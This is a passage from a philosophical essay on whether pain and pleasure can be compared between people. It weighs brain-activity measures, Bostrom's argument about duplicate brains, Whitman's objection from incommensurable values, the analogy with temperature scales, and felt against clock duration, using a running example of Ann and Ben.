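A computer could apply any of these rules, so the Church–Turing argument that comparisons must be computable doesn't help to choose one. The psychological laws that Harsanyi hoped would fix the exchange rate don't help either, if they only predict what Ann and Ben will do.

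We can still find faults with some of the measures. Walking distance fails as a measure, as Jevons's example of rain and tea suggests, because if Ben feels everything three times as strongly as Ann, he also minds walking three times as much, so the two would walk equally far. Counting noticeable steps fails because a person who notices finer differences gets a higher count without feeling anything more strongly.

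Measuring intensity by the share of neurons involved makes the size of Ben's loss depend on neurons that play no part in it. Suppose 50 million of those uninvolved neurons die. The 9 million that do take part are now 18% of those left, so his loss counts for twice as much and P wins. It would be odd if the death of uninvolved neurons made him feel twice as bad. A defender could reply that intensity just is the proportion of a brain's capacity that a feeling takes up, but they would have to argue for that.

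### Redundant parts and duplicate brains

Counting impulses avoids that problem, but Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, gives reason to doubt that more activity always means more experience. He asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or only one, and argues that they have two. He then assumes that a computer running a suitable program would have experiences, and imagines turning one such computer into two by splitting each of its copper wires lengthwise:

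1. Electrical signals pass along the wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a plane dividing the wire into an upper and a lower half.
3. We insert a thin sheet of insulation along the plane.
4. We move the two halves far apart.

The process starts with one stream of experience and ends with two. Drawing an imaginary plane changes nothing, and moving apart two halves that already work separately shouldn't create an experience, so the second stream must begin when the insulation is added. Before that, current could flow around a blockage in one half by crossing into the other. Afterwards, each half would respond to its own inputs, whatever happened in the other.

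Bostrom concludes that duplicating each small component of a computer doesn't double the experience if the outputs of each pair still join. The computer has twice as many parts but still carries out one computation. The strength of the electrical signals also plays no computational role in his idealized machine.

Now suppose that Ben's 100 million neurons are really 50 million joined pairs that work in the same way. His loss then involves 4.5 million pairs, against 6 million neurons for Ann's gain. One of his units is worth 1.5 of hers, and L wins. If his neurons instead formed two independent circuits, each sufficient for the whole experience, he would have two experiences and the rate would still be 3. The extrapolator could tell these cases apart by inspecting the wiring. But extra neurons in a real brain would probably be neither joined copies nor a separate mind, and Bostrom's argument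 gives less guidance about those.

Bostrom also argues that a computer built from parts that work only with some probability might have a fractional amount of experience, such as 0.85 of a stream of experience, with no change in how the experience feels. If Ben's pain fell from 1 unit to 0.3 in this way, he wouldn't notice. In Bostrom's view there would still be less pain, in the same sense as when one person suffers instead of two. Nobody could test a measure of this quantity against what people report.

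Bostrom argues partly on ethical grounds that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than one. If a duplicate added no experience, copying a brain in agony would cause no further pain. If the universe is also infinite and already contains every possible brain state, nobody could ever cause any pain. *Re: Bostrom Paper*, a reply posted to a mailing list in 2008, calls the argument from an infinite universe "wishful thinking". The objection is fair against the ethical part of Bostrom's case, because an unwelcome conclusion can still be true.

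But Bostrom has another argument that doesn't rely on ethics. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure the cosmic background radiation at 3.1 kelvins by mistake, even if its true temperature is 2.7. Such mistakes are rare, but if identical experiences counted as one, there would be as many mistaken experiences as accurate ones, so our own measurements would tell us little about the true temperature.

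### Wants without a common unit

All four measures assume that a single quantity in the brain can represent how much a person gains. Glen Whitman denies this in a blog post, *IUC in the ICU* (2006). He concedes that pleasure might be comparable between people, perhaps through levels of dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal. But people also value things that hurt. A fighter near death after a brutal battle may be in terrible pain and still think there is value in having fought well.

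Whitman's other example is a man who abstains from sex for moral reasons and then gives in. The man may feel both ecstasy and guilt at once, and Whitman suspects we would have to measure these on different dimensions, in different units. He thinks of preferences as patterns that people want their lives to follow, and of utility as how well things fit the pattern. He doubts there is any unit of fit for comparing how far Ann's life moved toward her pattern with how far Ben's moved away from his.

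Whitman notices that this argument might also rule out comparisons within one person, and replies that people somehow negotiate between their conflicting impulses. That reply weakens his point about chemicals. If Ann's brain can weigh guilt against ecstasy, her choices can put the two on one scale even if they don't share a chemical. His better point is that the balance differs from person to person. Nothing weighs Ann's guilt against Ben's ecstasy the way her brain weighs it against her own.

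One could look for the missing unit in the strength of individual desires. Barrett argues in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires* (2019) that theories that equate welfare with getting what one wants can solve the problem of comparing welfare between people by distinguishing desires from preferences. In *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being* (2022), he discusses the objection that no such theory plausibly explains how a person's overall well-being depends on her desires, at least when she gains or loses desires.

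A similar problem arises when two people have different numbers of desires. Suppose all their desires are equally strong, and Ann has fulfilled 6 of her 8 and Ben 9 of his 15. Ben has fulfilled more desires, but Ann has fulfilled a larger share, 75% against his 60%. Even if the machine could measure the strength of every desire, someone would still have to decide whether totals or shares matter.

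### How temperature got its scale

The realist's best reply is still the comparison with temperature. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between, and physicists couldn't tell by looking at the liquids which one expanded evenly. They chose the temperature scale by how much it explained.

Physicists made progress anyway. In the 1840s, Victor Regnault found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings, while air thermometers gave matching readings even when he changed the density of the air. This was a reason to trust air thermometers more. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined a temperature scale by the behaviour of an ideal heat engine, which doesn't depend on any particular substance.

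We could test linking principles for pain in the same way. A good one should give consistent results for burns, cold and pressure, and should work for Ann and Ben without special adjustments. Suppose we could use total brain activity to predict how much a pain distracts someone, with the same formula for everyone, but using the share of neurons involved would require a different constant for each person. That would be evidence for the principle based on total activity, and only someone who examined many brains in detail could get it.

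The choice of unit would still be a convention, but a harmless one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* points out, nobody disputes that the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is a convention. We could also choose any unit for pain, provided we used the same one for Ann and Ben.

The analogy with temperature fails because we need a common scale to predict how heat flows between two people, but not to predict how they act on their pain. Suppose that Ann's hand is at 34°C and Ben's is at 32°C. When they shake hands, heat flows from Ann to Ben. If we tripled the number for Ben's temperature to 96, we would wrongly predict that heat flows from Ben to Ann. If we instead tripled the numbers for all of Ben's pains, we could divide by 3 in every formula that connects his pain to what he does. Every prediction would stay the same, and no interaction between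 his pain and Ann's would show that we were wrong.

The realist can answer that a theory without the extra factor of 3 is simpler. Simplicity is a good reason to reject arbitrary factors once we have chosen a measure, but it may not determine which measure to choose. Total activity might best explain distraction while the share of neurons best explains learning, and then neither would play the role in a theory of pain that temperature plays in physics.

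Once one quantity explained expansion, the flow of heat and the working of engines, there was no point in asking whether it was really temperature. But if total activity explained everything that pain does, many people would still ask whether it was also how much the pain hurts. For those who think a feeling is nothing more than its role in a mind, this question is empty, and the analogy with temperature is much closer.

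### Where the positions part

People could agree on every figure in the table of Ann's gain and Ben's loss and still draw different conclusions, because they disagree about what we are comparing. If Ann's utility is only an index of her choices, none of the four measures captures it, so it is a mistake to ask which one is right. If it is the strength of her pleasure, one of them may be right. Simon Knutsson doesn't believe that pleasure and pain exist in amounts with enough structure to be added up, though even approximate amounts would do if they had that structure. If he is right, the machine might still find that Ann's pain is worse than Ben's, but not that two smaller pains add up to a larger one.

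People who do believe in such amounts can disagree about whether we could ever discover the linking principle. The answer depends largely on whether explaining what pain does is enough to explain how much it hurts. More data about Ann and Ben or a faster machine wouldn't resolve that question, but a good philosophical argument might.

The remaining disagreement is about whether comparisons need a moral premise. Suppose we have found the right measure of intensity. Ann and Ben are each in pain for ten minutes, Ann at intensity 6 and Ben at intensity 4, but the ten minutes feel like twenty to Ben. If we multiply intensity by clock time, Ann's pain comes to 60 and Ben's to 40. If we use felt time, Ben's comes to 80. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the choice between clock time and felt time as an open question, along with whether pains of the same intensity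 could differ in their degree of consciousness. The answers might matter a great deal for some comparisons, because small animals or future digital minds might experience time very differently from us, as Mogensen suggests in *Welfare and felt duration*.

Someone who cared about nobody's welfare might still want to know how intense Ben's pain was and how long it felt, because both could help explain what he did next. But once she knew the intensity and both durations, deciding which duration to multiply the intensity by would explain nothing more about him. She could leave that question open, but a machine that had to choose between sparing Ann and sparing Ben would need to answer it.
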